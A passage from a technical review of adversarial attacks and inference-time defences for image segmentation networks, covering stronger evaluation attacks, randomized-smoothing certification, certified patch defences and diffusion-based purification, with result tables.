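| Changes the image until a detector rates it as clean | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Changes the image to reduce a self-supervised loss | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

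Four defences made their base network less robust, and one made no difference. The other four improved on base networks that had almost no robustness. Only the last of these helped much, and its 33.7% is well below what adversarially trained networks in the same table achieve without any defence at inference.

The defence that raises confidence in the predicted class cannot correct errors, because it leaves the prediction unchanged. Its large apparent gain comes from flattening the loss, which deprives gradient-based attacks of a direction to follow. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues used RayS, a query attack that needs only the final label, accuracy under attack was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

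A default setting in AutoAttack also inflated some results. When AutoAttack fails to fool a network, it returns the original image instead of its best attempt. Several researchers had run it on a robust base network and passed the outputs through their defence, so most of their "attacked" images were clean. The differential-equation layer scored 60.9% accuracy on this transfer test. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when the test used the strongest perturbations found, including those that had failed on the base network.

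Other re-tests needed a better gradient. The defence that compares altered copies produces a series of intermediate images, and averaging the gradients over all of them helped reduce accuracy from 51.0% to 3.7%. For the generative model in the last row, the original test had replaced the purifier's gradient with the identity function (BPDA), although the purifier's ordinary network layers have a usable gradient. Using the real gradient, averaged over 200 random draws, halved the accuracy. The BPDA test of the Wiener filter on street scenes may have the same flaw.

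A tester should therefore transfer failed perturbations as well as successful ones, try query attacks, attack the full defence with its true gradient where one exists, and average over any randomness. If an attack designed for the defence does worse than one that ignores it, the tester should suspect that the designed attack is flawed.

Some defenders have responded by making these tests slower to run. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, complicate their purifier for classifiers so that an adaptive attack takes longer to compute. This may deter some attackers, but the defender must do extra computation on every image, while the attacker does it only on the images worth attacking. The added complexity also makes the defence harder to evaluate, so a high score is less informative.

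### Attacks that stop pushing on pixels already lost

Segmentation needed better attacks for a reason of its own. An attacker can keep raising the usual loss without flipping any more labels.

The gradient makes the problem worse, because each pixel contributes to it in proportion to $1 - p_a$, where $p_a$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.1 for a correctly classified pixel with $p_a = 0.9$ and 0.9 for a misclassified pixel with $p_a = 0.1$. The misclassified pixel therefore has nine times as much influence on the attacker's next step, even though the attack has already succeeded there. This conflict does not arise with a classifier, because the attacker has only one label to flip.

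Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into correct pixels C and wrong pixels W and gave them different weights:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\sum_{a \in C} -\log p_a \;+\; \lambda \sum_{a \in W} -\log p_a, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0, so only correctly classified pixels count. Halfway through, a correct pixel has three times the weight of a wrong one, and by the end the weights are almost equal. Keeping λ at 0 throughout works less well, because misclassified pixels that the attack ignores can become correct again.

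They also showed that ordinary PGD becomes much stronger with more steps. An adversarially trained PSPNet scored 28.8 mIoU on Cityscapes after 10 steps, 17.3 after 20, 9.3 after 40 and 4.0 after 100. Testing with only 10 steps would have made the network appear moderately robust.

SegPGD treats a pixel as simply right or wrong, so its weight jumps when the label flips. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the jump with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label:

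$$L = \sum_a w_a \cdot (-\log p_a), \qquad w_a = \frac{p_a}{\|\mathbf{p}_a\|_2}$$

where $\mathbf{p}_a$ is the vector of all class probabilities at pixel a. With two classes, the weight is 0.99 at $p_a$ = 0.9 and 0.11 at $p_a$ = 0.1. If the attacker treats the weight as a constant, it cancels the imbalance in the example above, and the two pixels pull equally hard. After 100 steps at about 8/255 on Pascal VOC, DeepLabV3 scored 6.8 under PGD, 2.7 under SegPGD and almost 0 under CosPGD.

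Agnihotri and colleagues found that weak attacks can also lead to wrong rankings of networks. PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD, but less robust after five or more. Comparisons of defences under short attacks may be unreliable for the same reason.

### An ensemble of attacks

Croce, Singh and Hein took a third approach by running several attacks on each image and keeping the most damaging result. Their Semantic Ensemble Attack (SEA) uses three losses:

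- The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction and the true label. It is bounded, and its gradient vanishes as $p_a$ approaches 0, so lost pixels drop out by themselves.
- Masked cross-entropy, which counts only the pixels that are still correct.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy, which also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class.

The last of these aims at mIoU instead of pixel accuracy. An attacker cannot optimise mIoU one image at a time, because it pools pixels over the whole test set. But removing the false positives from the denominator gives an upper bound for each class s:

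$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s + FP_s} \;\le\; \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

$N_s$ is the number of pixels of class s, the sum of true positives and false negatives, and no perturbation can change it. Each correct pixel therefore adds a fixed amount to the bound, proportional to $1/N_s$, and the attacker can lower the bound one image at a time. A correct pixel of a rare class, such as cyclists, adds far more to the bound than a correct pixel of road.

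The table gives mIoU on Pascal VOC after 300 steps of each attack. DDC-AT is an early form of adversarial training for segmentation, and the last two rows use the robust-backbone network of Croce, Singh and Hein.

| Network | ε | Clean | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 0.5/255 | 77.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 8.6 |
| DDC-AT | 2/255 | 76.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Robust backbone | 8/255 | 75.9 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
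| Robust backbone | 12/255 | 75.9 | 26.4 | 15.8 | 5.5 |

SEA did the most damage in each case, and the difference was large where there was still accuracy to lose. At 12/255, the robust network keeps a fifth of its clean score under SegPGD but only 7% under SEA.

These results contradict the claim that CosPGD is stronger than SegPGD, though the two comparisons used different networks and numbers of steps. The disagreement is a reason to run more than one attack. Work on better losses has continued, for example with TsallisPGD in 2026.

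### Robustness that vanished when the objective changed

DDC-AT had looked robust because its original tests were short and used similar losses. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) examined these two weaknesses separately by attacking PSPNet networks on Cityscapes at ε = 0.03 (about 8/255), first with longer PGD and then with a different objective.

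Their attack, CIRA+, adds to the usual loss a second goal of pushing the network's internal features towards a random vector. In a space with so many dimensions, a random vector is very unlikely to resemble the original features, so moving towards it destroys the information that the final layers need. The table gives mIoU.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
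| Normal | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| DDC-AT | 71.7 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 0.5 |
| Half attacked images | 69.0 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 0.7 |
| Only attacked images | 42.5 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Increasing the number of attack steps halved DDC-AT's score, and the new objective removed nearly all of what remained. DDC-AT was the best of the four networks under six steps of PGD, but it did almost as badly as the undefended network under CIRA+. Only the network trained entirely on attacked images kept a meaningful score, and it had lost 32 points on clean images.

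Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that training on a mix of clean and attacked images leads to gradient masking that happens to disrupt PGD. The results fit this hypothesis well. The network trained on half clean and half attacked images withstood PGD better than the one trained only on attacked images, but collapsed when the attack used a different signal.

In their 2024 follow-up, Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on 22 robust networks and found that no attack was strongest on all of them. On a DeepLabv3 network trained with DDC-AT, the DAG attack with a small step size lowered mIoU, averaged over images, only from 49.6 to 45.3. Tripling the step size lowered it to 20.8, and the strongest single attack lowered it to 0.6. Testing with small-step DAG alone would have missed that this network had no robustness.

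Pixel accuracy also hid failures, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in Pascal VOC's validation images. A PSPNet trained only on attacked images kept 39% accuracy over all pixels under the combined attack, but 8% on the objects.

### Earlier results that rest on weak attacks

A defence's accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on its accuracy against a determined attacker. Low accuracy therefore shows that the defence is weak, even if the attack was crude, but high accuracy may fall under a stronger attack.

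By this reasoning, the negative findings of 2017 and 2018 still hold. Ten steps of a plain iterative attack defeated JPEG compression, blur and colour changes on a segmentation network, and a stronger attack could only lower those scores further. The six-point advantage of multi-scale inference is less certain because it was measured with the same short attack, and nobody has shown that it would hold against a 300-step attack with a loss suited to segmentation.

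The positive results for filters and denoisers are much weaker evidence. Croce, Singh and Hein note that researchers tested autoencoders and Wiener filters for segmentation only with limited attacks, and that stronger tests have broken similar defences for classifiers. The attacks on the DAPAS autoencoder and the Wiener filter used too few iterations by 2023 standards, and the one on DAPAS was not designed to account for the defence.

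The brain-scan reformer and the RAW mapping were both tested with DAG, which can be very weak on some networks. The bigger problem is that the attacks targeted the bare network without including the defence. Replacing DAG with SEA would not be enough, because a perturbation that is stronger against the bare network may still lose its effect when a denoiser alters it. Both defences still need to be tested against an attack with a segmentation-specific loss, run for hundreds of steps through the denoiser and the network together. The redundant driving networks need the same test, with the attack targeting all three at once.

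The evidence for small gains from averaging over flips and crops is stronger, because the attacks targeted the complete system, but it comes from classifiers. Some votes over noisy copies of an image can be safer still, because they come with a proof that no future attack within a given radius can change the result.

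## 2021–2025: random noise and majority votes with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes a majority vote. Whatever method the attacker uses, a perturbation smaller than a known size, called the certified radius, cannot change the result of the vote. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this for image classifiers in 2019, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended it to segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021).

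### From noise to a certified radius

Take a classifier f that gives an image x one label. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every colour value and returns the label that f gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the winning label has probability p > 1/2, then g returns the same label for every perturbed image x + δ with

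$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67, because 75% of normally distributed values lie below 0.67 standard deviations above the mean.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so a label that covers most of the first must also cover much of the second. In the worst case, f switches labels at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with a share p of the first cloud on the near side. Moving the cloud towards that boundary by the length of δ reduces the share to

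$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

This argument holds whatever the attacker knows about the defence. EOT defeated random resizing, but it can't defeat smoothing within the certified radius, because no perturbation that small works on most draws. But the operator has to draw fresh noise for each image, because an attacker who knew the exact draws in advance could attack those particular copies.

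Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the operator estimates it from n noisy copies and accepts a small probability α of being wrong. If all 100 copies agree and α is 0.001, the operator can conclude only that p is at least 0.93, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. A larger radius requires more copies or stronger noise.

### Two million votes at once

A segmentation network assigns millions of labels, and the obvious ways of applying smoothing to them fail. Treating the whole label map as a single label means that a change at any pixel counts as a different label, so no label map wins a majority. If each pixel is certified separately and the smallest radius is reported, one unstable pixel ruins the result for the whole image. The errors also add up, since a 0.1% risk of error at each of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes image could mean about 2,100 false certificates.

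Fischer and colleagues let the network abstain at unstable pixels. They fix a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1 and keep a pixel's label only if its probability under noise exceeds τ. Every pixel that passes has the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). Their algorithm, SegCertify, works as follows:

1. Segment a few noisy copies (10 in the image experiments) and take the most frequent label at each pixel as a guess.
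2. Segment n fresh noisy copies and count how often the guess recurs at each pixel. Using the same copies for both steps would bias the test in favour of the guess.
3. For each pixel, compute a p-value: the probability of a count at least this high if the label's true probability were only τ.
4. Apply the Holm correction, which sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with α/N, α/(N−1) and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large.
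5. Keep the labels that passed and abstain everywhere else.

With probability at least 1 − α, the result contains no false certificate anywhere in the image.

The correction makes the test much stricter than τ alone would. With α = 0.001 and 2.1 million pixels, the first p-value must be below 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. For τ = 0.75 and 100 copies, at least 98 copies must agree to reach that level. A pixel with 97 agreeing copies can pass only after 77% of all pixels have already passed.

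With too few copies, the test can't certify anything. For τ = 0.94 and 300 copies, even unanimous agreement gives a p-value of 0.94³⁰⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻⁹, which is still too large to certify the result. Fischer and colleagues saw this in their experiments with 300 copies, where certified accuracy declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed.

### The size of a certified perturbation

In the main experiments, σ was 0.25 and τ was 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.169 on a 0–1 colour scale. Fischer and colleagues sometimes ran the network on a shrunken image, but they always certified the result at full size, which is 2048 × 1024 pixels for Cityscapes. With three colours per pixel, that makes 6.3 million values. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, each value can change by

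$$\frac{0.169}{\sqrt{6{,}291{,}456}} \approx 0.00007$$

or about 0.017 of one grey level out of 255. If the attacker puts everything into a single value, it can change by 43 levels. In an image file that stores whole grey levels, the guarantee covers a change of one level in about 1,850 of the 6.3 million values, roughly as many as a square of 25 × 25 pixels contains.

The usual L∞ attacks are far larger than the certified radius. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of 79, 467 times that radius. A smoothed network may still resist some attacks of this size, but the proof does not cover them.

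Perturbations within the radius can still do serious damage. In one hand-picked example, Fischer and colleagues ruined an ordinary network's segmentation of a street scene with a perturbation whose L2 norm was limited to 0.16.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A σ of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, and over a whole Cityscapes image the noise has a typical length of about 630, some 3,700 times the certified radius. The network therefore has to recognise scenes in heavily noisy images, even though the guarantee covers only changes too small to see.

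The guarantee also applies when an operator runs the algorithm on an image that may already have been attacked. A label certified on that image is the most frequent label for every image within the radius, including the clean original if the attacker stayed within it. The guarantee covers only whether the label changes, so a label that was wrong on the clean image can be certified too.

Fischer and colleagues state their theorem for the network with abstention, but the proof covers only the most frequent label. A perturbation within the radius could lower that label's share from just above 75% to just above 50%. The label would still be the most frequent, but its share would be below τ, so the algorithm would abstain. An attacker might therefore be able to force abstentions on certified pixels, though not relabel them. A label needs a share of at least 91% on the clean image to stay above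 τ under every perturbation within the radius.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

Fischer and colleagues tested HRNetV2 on 100 images each from Cityscapes and Pascal Context, a set of everyday photographs with 59 classes, which they resized to 480 × 480 pixels. Certified accuracy is the share of pixels that are both certified and correct. In the table, "half" means the network processed each noisy copy at half its width and height.

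| Dataset | Scale | σ | τ | Radius | Certified accuracy | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 93 |
| Cityscapes | Full | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 92 |
| Cityscapes | Half | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 76 |
| Cityscapes | Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% | 76 |
| Cityscapes | Half | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 82% | 16% | 229 |
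| Pascal Context | Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 55% | 22% | 19 |
| Pascal Context | Full | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 17% | 41% | 18 |
| Pascal Context | Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 36% | 21% | 16 |

An ordinary HRNetV2 labels 97% of Cityscapes pixels and 77% of Pascal Context pixels correctly, in about half a second or less per image. The best certified results, 88% and 55%, are 9 and 22 points lower and take over 100 times as long to compute. Computing p-values took about 30 seconds of each Cityscapes run, and running the network took most of the rest.

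At σ = 0.5, halving the image's height and width raised certified accuracy on Cityscapes from 34% to 86%. Fischer and colleagues explain that shrinking an image removes noise. If each new pixel is the average of four old ones, the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the level they used in training. The guarantee still holds because the resizing becomes part of the function f.

The certified mIoU on Cityscapes was 59 at σ = 0.25 and full scale, against 81 for the ordinary network. Unlike certified accuracy, this figure is not a guaranteed minimum, because a pixel where the algorithm abstains on the clean image could receive a wrong label under attack. Such false positives would lower the IoU of the wrongly assigned class.

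### A denoiser in place of training on noise

Fischer and colleagues trained their network on images with noise of σ = 0.25. This changes the weights, so their method is an inference-time defence only for someone who already has such a network. The training also lowered mIoU on clean images, even when no smoothing was applied, from 81 to 57 on Cityscapes and from 42 to 18 on Pascal Context.

Smoothing works poorly without this training. In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) ran SegCertify at σ = 0.25 on an HRNet trained only on clean images and got a certified accuracy of 18% on Cityscapes.

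To fix this, they passed the noisy image through a diffusion model, which has learned to remove Gaussian noise, before segmenting it. They used a public model with 552 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, and matched its noise setting to σ. The proof still applies because it holds for any function f, including a denoiser followed by a network. Earlier denoising defences such as DAPAS had no such guarantee because they denoised the attacker's image without first adding random noise.

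With the denoiser, the same HRNet reached 58% instead of 18%. On quarter-scale images, it reached 78% with the denoiser and 34% without it. The diffusion model handles only images of 256 × 256 pixels, so Laousy and colleagues had to shrink each street scene and enlarge it again, which loses fine detail. On full-size Cityscapes images, the denoiser raised the running time from 93 to 131 seconds.

Removing the noise in a single step worked better than removing it in the many small steps that diffusion models normally use to generate images. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.25, a single step gave 77% certified accuracy with a large vision transformer, compared with 70% for many steps. In one photograph, the repeated steps erased a flower pot and a person reading.

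Laousy and colleagues report an average gain of 21 points in certified accuracy over earlier methods. That figure compares their transformer with the noise-trained HRNet at full scale, where the HRNet copes badly with strong noise. The half-scale results of Fischer and colleagues, on the same 100 images per dataset, are a harder test:

| Dataset | Radius | Noise-trained HRNet, full scale | Noise-trained HRNet, half scale | Denoiser and transformer |
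|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.17 | 88% | 88% | 77% |
| Cityscapes | 0.34 | 34% | 86% | 65% |
| Pascal Context | 0.17 | 55% | 48% | 67% |
| Pascal Context | 0.34 | 17% | 36% | 54% |

On Cityscapes, the noise-trained network at half scale is 11 to 21 points better than the denoiser and transformer. On Pascal Context, the denoiser and transformer are ahead, although some of that lead must come from the stronger segmentation network. The denoiser's clearest benefit is that it allows certification of a network whose weights can't be changed.

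### Certified medical images

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images in a second paper, *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*. They trained the segmentation networks on clean medical images but kept the ImageNet denoiser, which had not been trained on medical data. The table gives certified Dice scores for ResUNet++, a relative of U-Net, on the JSRT set of 247 X-rays.

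| σ | Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

Lungs and hearts are large enough that they can still be segmented after strong noise and denoising, but the clavicles are too thin. SegCertify with a noise-trained network did slightly better at σ = 0.25, with a Dice score of 0.83 on the clavicles. At σ = 1, it scored 0.07 or lower on all three structures.

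On skin lesions at σ = 1, SegCertify abstained on only 1% of pixels but had a certified Dice score of 0.00, while the version with the denoiser abstained on 6% and scored 0.77. A low abstention rate by itself therefore does not show that the segmentation is accurate, because a network that labels everything as healthy skin, whatever the noise, is easy to certify.

These Dice scores, like the certified mIoU, are not strict minimums, because the pixels where the algorithm abstained could become false positives under attack.

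### Coarser labels for unstable pixels

When a pixel's label fluctuates under noise, it often alternates between related classes, such as "car" and "truck". SegCertify abstains at such a pixel, although a planner that only needs to avoid obstacles may not need the distinction. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) instead certifies a broader class. It arranges the 19 Cityscapes classes in a tree, in which "bus", for example, belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" belongs to "dynamic obstacle".

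The AdaptiveCertify algorithm first averages the class probabilities over a few noisy copies. It chooses a higher level of the tree for pixels where the top two classes have closer average probabilities. It then segments fresh copies, replaces each label with its ancestor at the chosen level, and tests the counts as SegCertify does. Reusing the first copies for the test would invalidate the guarantee.

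Certifying every pixel as "everything" would be easy but worthless, so Anani and colleagues also introduced a score that penalises broad labels. A correct certified pixel earns

$$1 - \frac{\log G}{\log K}$$

where K is the number of fine classes and G is how many of them the certified label includes. A fine label earns 1. If "human" includes only "person" and "rider", it earns 0.76. For SegCertify, the average of this score over all pixels equals certified accuracy.

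The change reduced abstentions much more than it raised the score. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.25, abstentions fell from 7.3% to 5.2% and the score rose from 0.89 to 0.90. At σ = 0.5, abstentions fell from 26% to 15% and the score rose from 0.41 to 0.44. COCO-Stuff has 171 classes, which allows more grouping, and its abstentions at σ = 0.25 fell from 21.7% to 14.2%.

Certification is still weakest at object boundaries. On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels and 5.1% of other pixels, and AdaptiveCertify reduced these rates to 13.7% and 3.7%. A coarser label can't help much where a pedestrian meets the road, because the two classes have little in common.

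### Patches: mask, inpaint, segment, vote

An attacker can also stick a printed patch on a wall or vehicle. The patch covers a small area but may change the pixels there completely. A change from 0 to 1 in a single colour value is already six times the radius of 0.169, so Gaussian smoothing offers no useful guarantee against patches.

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) assumes a limit on the perturbation's area instead of its norm. Its method, demasked smoothing, hides different parts of the image in turn, fills each gap with an inpainting network, segments the completed images and compares the results. It works with any segmentation network and needs no retraining. Because it uses a fixed set of masks and no random noise, its guarantee has no failure probability, but the operator must assume a maximum patch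 size.

The stronger version, certified recovery, corrects the output. It divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked images, each showing every fifth column. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two of the five masked images. If all five segmentations of the clean image agree at a pixel, at least three still agree after the attack, so the majority vote there can't change. In general, if a patch can affect up to T of the masked images, the vote needs at least 2T + 1 in total.

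The weaker version, certified detection, raises an alert. It slides a wide masking strip across the image so that, wherever a patch is, at least one position hides it completely. The operator keeps the ordinary segmentation and marks a pixel as verified if all the inpainted versions give it the same label. If a pixel is verified on the clean image, any patch that changes its label triggers an alert. To avoid the alert, the patch would have to change the label in every version, including the one in which the mask hides the patch, which is impossible.

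Yatsura and colleagues tested both versions on ADE20K, which has 150 classes, using the BEiT-B transformer. Patch sizes are shares of the image area. Large classes are those that fill more than 20% of the images they appear in, such as road and sky. Certified recall is the share of a class's pixels with a correct certified label, averaged over classes.

| | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 1% | 0.5% |
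| mIoU on clean images | 53.1 | 24.9 |
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57.3% | 41.3% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| False alerts on clean images | 20.0% | – |

Recovery halves the mIoU on clean images, unsurprisingly, since the inpainting network has to fill in four fifths of each image. Inpainting is still essential. An older classifier defence, adapted to segment the visible strip directly, had an mIoU of 0.4 on 200 images. Adding inpainting before segmentation raised it to 9.1, and demasked smoothing reached 19.1 with the same segmentation network.

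Mask direction also matters. Recovery certified 46.2% of pixels with vertical strips but 31.7% with horizontal ones. Yatsura and colleagues suggest that this is because a vertical strip usually crosses the horizon and so includes some of each large background region.

Detection leaves the ordinary segmentation unchanged, but it raises a false alert on a fifth of correctly labelled pixels. An alert also indicates only that something may be wrong, so a car would need a safe response to frequent alerts. Neither version can protect small objects well, because a patch can cover them completely.

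Recovery takes less computation than Gaussian smoothing. On five graphics cards, it took about 1.2 hours for 2,000 images, or roughly 11 seconds of one card's time per image. The comparison is rough because the SegCertify tests used different cards and image sizes.

### Certificates in a tenth of a second

A minute per image is far too slow for driving. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid sampling by building a network that cannot react strongly to small changes. They constrain every layer so that the output scores move by at most L times the length of the perturbation. The gap between a pixel's two highest scores then gives its radius directly:

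$$R_a = \frac{\text{gap}_a}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The attacker has one perturbation budget for all pixels. A perturbation of length ε can flip a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². If 1,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.01, an attacker with ε = 0.1 could flip any one of them, but at most 100 together. SegCertify does not apply this joint limit and assumes that every pixel with a radius smaller than ε could be flipped.

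On 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images, the two methods compare as follows:

| ε | Constrained network | Time | SegCertify | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.8% | 0.1 s | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | 77.3% | 0.1 s | 84.8% | 63 s |

The constrained network is about 600 times faster and loses 1 to 8 points of certified accuracy, but it needs special training, so it is an alternative to inference-time defences. Its guarantees can also be weak on small objects. For polyps in colonoscopy images, Massena and colleagues could prove only that an attack with ε = 0.1 makes the network miss at most 61% of polyp pixels.

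Other researchers have used more computation to get tighter guarantees. Localized smoothing uses the fact that a pixel's label depends mostly on nearby pixels. Massena and colleagues cite a running time for this method of 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image with 153,600 noisy copies.

A different kind of guarantee can cover larger perturbations, but only random ones. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, sample perturbations from a chosen distribution, run an unmodified network on each, and calculate a region that will contain its output for most further samples. This suits sensor noise or changes in lighting. But the guarantee allows a small share of exceptions, and an attacker deliberately searches for the rare perturbation that does harm.

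## 2022–2026: purifying the input with diffusion models

Randomized smoothing can certify predictions only against perturbations far smaller than those used in ordinary attacks. Purification aims to remove larger perturbations but offers no such guarantee. A generative model trained to produce natural images reconstructs the input image before the network processes it, ideally without the perturbation. PixelDefend, an early purifier, failed against an adaptive attack in 2018. Since 2022, researchers have turned to diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, and tested them mostly on classifiers.

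### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, developers mix a clean image x with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation 1:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to nearly 0 as t goes from 0 to 1,000, so the image gradually turns into pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and t and predicts ε. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards in small steps.

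Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which starts partway instead:

1. Mix the possibly attacked image with noise, up to a modest step t*.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0. Each step enlarges the pixel values slightly to undo the shrinking, subtracts a share of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Pass the result to the classifier, whose weights stay as they were.

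On CIFAR-10 they stopped a tenth of the way, which with the usual noise schedule means $\bar\alpha$ ≈ 0.9. The mixing step scales the image by √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1. In that range, a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.063, which the mixing step shrinks to 0.060. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about five times the size of the perturbation.

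This comparison makes the noise look more effective than it is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation of 0.060 at every one of them has an L2 length of 3.3. Noise typically moves the image by only 0.32 in any one direction, so the clean and attacked images are ten standard deviations apart. Someone who had both images could tell which one the noise had been added to, with about one error in ten million tries. The noise hides the perturbation at each pixel but not the pattern it forms across the image, and the defence depends on the diffusion model not restoring that pattern.

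### Too little noise and too much

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, though not how close they are at a given step. They also bounded the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean one. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 + A\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\bar\alpha} - 1} + \tfrac{B}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\bar\alpha}$$

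where A is at least √(2d) for an image with d colour values and B limits the size of the diffusion model's corrections. The last two terms grow with the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\bar\alpha$ = 0.9, the second term is at least 26, while the perturbation itself has a length of at most 3.5. The bound is lowest with no noise at all, so it captures the harm that purification can do and none of the benefit.

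As Nie and colleagues increased t*, and with it the amount of noise added, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The perturbation survives if too little noise is added, but too much may cause the diffusion model to turn a cat into a dog.

Purification can harm segmentation more than classification, because redrawing a window frame three pixels to the left misplaces its boundary. It can also erase faint, thin objects. Suppose a pole one pixel wide differs from its background by 0.2 on the −1 to 1 scale. Noise of 0.32 hides it at any single pixel. If the pole is 20 pixels long, the model can detect it by averaging along its length, which reduces the noise to about 0.07, but a two-pixel speck is too small for this to work. The same averaging can presumably also detect a faint perturbation that follows a consistent pattern, so a model that preserves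 poles well may also preserve perturbations.

Laousy and colleagues had a similar problem with repeated denoising steps in their certified segmentations.

### Purified aerial and satellite images

*Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (Yu, Ghamisi and Xu, 2024) tested purification on segmentation. Its method, UAD-RS, works like DiffPure but chooses the noise level automatically. It uses one diffusion model per dataset, trained only on clean images.

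To choose the level, UAD-RS purifies 100 attacked images at each of twelve settings, from 10 to 120 steps out of 1,000. It runs the results through the encoder of the network it protects and compares the features with those of clean training images. The measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which treats each set of features as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

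The best level is the one with the smallest distance, although the published pseudocode picks the largest, which must be a misprint. Yu and colleagues say that the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack, but it does need a batch of images from that attack. An operator who receives a mixture of clean and attacked images would have to sort them first or use one compromise level for all of them.

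The tests used seven attacks. FGSM, its iterative version (IFGSM), Carlini–Wagner (CW), Jitter and TPGD are white-box attacks, and Mixcut and Mixup are transfer attacks. TPGD pushes the network's predictions away from those it makes on the clean image. The two competing defences were Pix2Pix, a generative adversarial network that translates one image into another, and TGDN, a denoising network trained to make the features a network extracts from attacked images resemble those it extracts from clean ones.

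Vaihingen is a set of 33 aerial images with six land-cover classes. The table gives PSPNet's pixel accuracy and F1 (here, the Dice score averaged over classes) in percent. On clean images, PSPNet has a pixel accuracy of 83.6 and an F1 of 67.1.

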